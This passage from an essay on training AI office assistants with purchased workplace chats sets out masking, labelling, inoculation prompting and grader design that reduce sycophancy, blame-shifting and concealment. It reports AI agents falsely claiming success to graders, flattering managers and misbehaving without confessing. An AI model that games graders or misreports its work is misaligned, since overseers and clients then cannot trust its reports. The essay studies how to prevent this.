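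Developers can instead keep the thread and set the training loss to zero on selected messages, as they do for the other speakers' messages in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The manager's instruction stays in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to write it. To apply this to the outage thread, someone has to recognize that the message to the client is false, which requires understanding the whole thread. Having a language model read half a billion chat messages in context would cost far more than running a keyword search.

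Yang and colleagues argue that developers should choose and supplement data with sycophancy in mind at every stage of training, because measures aimed only at preference training come too late. They add that if sycophancy comes mainly from the earlier stages, developers' choice of data is more to blame than users' preferences.

### Labels that name the habit

A developer can also keep all the text and label it. In conditional training, every document starts with a label c, and the model learns to predict the text given that label:

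`L = −Σ_t log p(x_t | c, x_<t)`

Suppose an archive has 1,000 outage threads, and in 100 of them somebody gives the client a false cause. Without labels, a well-trained model assigns a 10 per cent probability to a false cause. Suppose a classifier then labels 80 of those 100 threads "evasive", along with 45 honest ones. It labels the other 875 "candid", and only 20 of them contain a false cause. Given the label "candid", the model should assign a 2.3 per cent probability to a false cause. The developer then puts the "candid" label in front of the model's work.

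Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training in 2023 by pretraining small models on text labeled good or bad. The method cut the rate of undesirable text, such as insults, by up to a factor of ten without making the models noticeably worse at other tasks. It would probably work less well for blame, because a plausible but false explanation is much harder to label than an insult.

Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted habit, trains on replies that show it, and removes the instruction when the model is deployed. Daniel Tan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with replies written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to reply in Spanish, the trained model wrote in capitals but mostly in English. The likely reason is that the instruction already made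 the model reply in Spanish, so training did not have to change its default language much.

In the same year, Nevan Wichers and colleagues tried the method on sycophancy. They used maths examples in which the user's proposed answer was always right, which can teach a model to agree without checking. When they added an instruction to assume that the user was right, the model still learned the maths but learned less sycophancy.

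For office data, the instruction might be "Reply as an engineer who hides faults from clients when her manager asks." A job title alone may not be enough. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the training prompt set a role without naming the belief, and much of the effect remained without the prompt.

After inoculation, a prompt that resembles the training instruction can still trigger the habit. An employer who tells an agent to "protect the team's reputation with clients" might do this by accident. A developer would have to test the model with many such prompts, including ones that an honest employer might write.

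Chen and colleagues proposed a version that needs no written instruction. They added the direction for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. This reduced the pressure on the model to shift in that direction itself, so it picked up less of the trait, with little loss of general ability. The method requires a reliable direction for the habit, and nobody has published one for blame-shifting or for hiding problems from a boss.

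### Reporting the messages instead of replaying them

Modal put its chief executive's Slack messages in the assistant's own turns. A developer could instead put the same messages in a case file that begins, "An engineer at a software firm wrote the following to her manager." In Wu and colleagues' experiment, presenting sentences as another person's thoughts or as worksheet examples reduced their effect on the model, but at least half of the effect remained.

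The models learned the text about equally well in all four frames, judging by how much their error in predicting unseen text of the same kind fell. Qwen3-8B learned the worksheets best, although they shifted its answers least. A developer could therefore change the frame and still teach a model most of what the sentences contain.

However, the belief extended beyond the person described in the frame. Wu and colleagues also asked the models about Jordan, who never appeared in training. Within each presentation, the models' judgements about themselves, Sam and Jordan changed by similar amounts, differing by at most 2.4 points. A model trained on thousands of case files about evasive engineers might become only a little more evasive itself but start to predict evasion from everyone it works with.

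A case file also gives the model less practice at doing the work. This matters less if the developer plans to use reinforcement learning (RL) afterwards, because the model can then practise in a simulated office.

### Adding honest examples

A developer can add good examples instead of removing bad ones. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google did this for sycophancy in 2023. They generated simple examples in which a user gave an opinion about a claim, but the correct answer didn't depend on that opinion. After a short round of fine-tuning on these examples, models repeated users' views up to 10 percentage points less often.

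Blameless incident reviews would be a natural source of training data for office work, but they have two weaknesses. People wrote them about people, whereas the invented documents that improved behaviour in Tice and colleagues' experiment were about AI systems. They also focus on faults in tools and procedures, so a model trained on many of them might answer every question about a failure with "The release tool allowed it." That is true of the outage, but it leaves out who made the change.

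A developer could deal with both weaknesses by having a model rewrite the reviews. In the new version, an AI agent makes the untested change and reports it within minutes, saying, "I applied the change without a test." The review then explains why the tool allowed the change. The developer would also need examples in which an agent correctly says that a fault was not its own, because a model trained only on confessions could learn to take the blame for faults it didn't cause.

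Such documents may not be enough on their own. In OpenAI's test, similar material had little effect on agents doing realistic work, although that material consisted of stories about good AIs in general rather than reviews of specific failures.

### Graders that reward an accurate report

Most buyers want office data for reinforcement learning (RL), where the grader matters more than anybody's wording. Suppose an agent earns 1 for success and h for accurately reporting a failure. If it reports success falsely, it earns 1 when the grader believes it, which happens with probability q, and 0 otherwise. After a failure, honesty pays better when

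`h > q`

Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and an honest report of failure earns h. If the grader accepts one false report of success in five, an h of 0.3 is enough to make honesty earn more than lying after a failure. This doesn't teach the agent to give up early. An agent that tries, succeeds with probability s and honestly reports any failure earns s + (1 − s)h on average, which is more than h if s is above zero and h is below 1. With an even chance of success and an h of 0.3, trying earns 0.65 on average and giving up earns 0.3.

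Researchers at OpenAI went further in December 2025 by rewarding a model's report on its work separately from the work itself. A version of GPT-5 answered a request and then wrote a "confession" about whether it had followed its instructions. The grader judged the confession only on honesty, and nothing in it could lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

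This resembles a blameless review, which also protects people from punishment for what they admit. But just as an engineer can lie to the client and then tell the review the truth, a model can lie to the client and then tell the truth in its private account. The grader for the outage task would therefore have to check the message to the client as well as the private account.

To teach an agent when to escalate, a developer can deduct points for each mistake and each interruption, in proportion to what it costs the employer. With enough varied tasks, training should push the agent towards the escalation threshold that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derived from those two costs. To encourage timely warnings, the developer can also deduct points for every step between the fault becoming visible and the agent reporting it.

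Developers can still include a simulated manager in the environment, as long as his mood doesn't affect the reward. They can check this by having the grader score the same record twice, once with a delighted manager at the end and once with a furious one. If the score changes, the grader is partly rewarding flattery.

Building these graders requires knowing what really happened. A builder who invents an office plants the fault and knows its cause, but a purchased archive may not contain the true cause if, for example, two people settled the matter by phone. The builder could keep the real company's records as the setting and plant new faults in them. That takes more work than comparing the agent's message with the one an employee sent, but that comparison would teach the agent to copy the employee.

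### The case for keeping the awkward messages

Every method that removes or weakens office habits risks removing some of what the buyer paid for. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2023: filtering toxic text out of the web data used for pretraining made models write less of it, but also made them worse at recognising it. A model that had never seen an evasive email might likewise be slow to notice that a supplier was evading its questions.

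Misreading a polite warning can be dangerous. In January 1982, during an Air Florida take-off in Washington, the first officer said several times that the engine readings didn't look right. The captain continued, and the aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac, killing 78 people. The linguist Charlotte Linde later studied cockpit conversations and found that crew members softened what they said to superiors, and that softened suggestions were more likely to fail. An AI assistant that reads staff messages needs to recognise "That doesn't seem right, does it?" as a possible warning, and it can learn this from office mail only if the developer leaves such hedges in.

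Bad examples may also make later training work better. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that small models pretrained with some text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, produced more toxic text at first, but that their toxicity was easier to reduce than that of models trained on cleaner data. They suggested that the models had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier for later interventions to target. If the same is true of blame-shifting, keeping some of it in early training data could help, provided that the developer later works to reduce it in the model.

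These arguments support keeping the messages so the model can learn to understand them, but not training the assistant to write them. Labels and masks serve that aim better than deleting all the messages, but they depend on knowing who was speaking to whom, which de-identification can hide.

A job title can identify a person even without a name, because a company has only one head of operations. A careful contractor might therefore replace every title with "employee". The outage thread would then show one employee telling another to mislead a client, and nobody could tell whether the second was deferring to a boss or agreeing with a friend.

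Labelling people by broad rank would keep some of this information. Suppose the contractor requires at least five people in each rank, and a failed startup had two founders, three managers and seven other staff. The founders and managers would have to share the label "senior". A model could still learn how junior staff wrote to their seniors, but not how the managers wrote to the founders. A large airline has enough people for finer ranks, so its archive could keep more of this information.

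### What buyers have said about screening

The published terms of the Spirit Airlines sale concern privacy. They exclude certain records, require de-identification and forbid Google to re-identify anyone. Smalley adds that Google and the flight attendants' union will choose the independent assessor together, and that the judge found the procedures consistent with data protection law. An assessor who follows these terms will check whether a reader could identify the engineer, but the terms don't require anyone to check whether her messages would teach a model to mislead clients.

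Neither Google nor any other buyer appears to have said publicly that it screens workplace messages for deference, blame-shifting or concealment. The sellers' promises to remove personal information don't cover such screening either. Buyers may do it privately, since developers routinely filter training text for quality and safety and rarely publish the details.

A developer that buys workplace chats could, without exposing any employee, disclose which habits it looked for, what share of messages it removed or labelled, whether it ever used employees' replies as the assistant's replies in training, and whether its graders score the manager's satisfaction. An employer choosing an office agent could compare these disclosures with the developer's published rules and test the agent on one of the employer's own outages.
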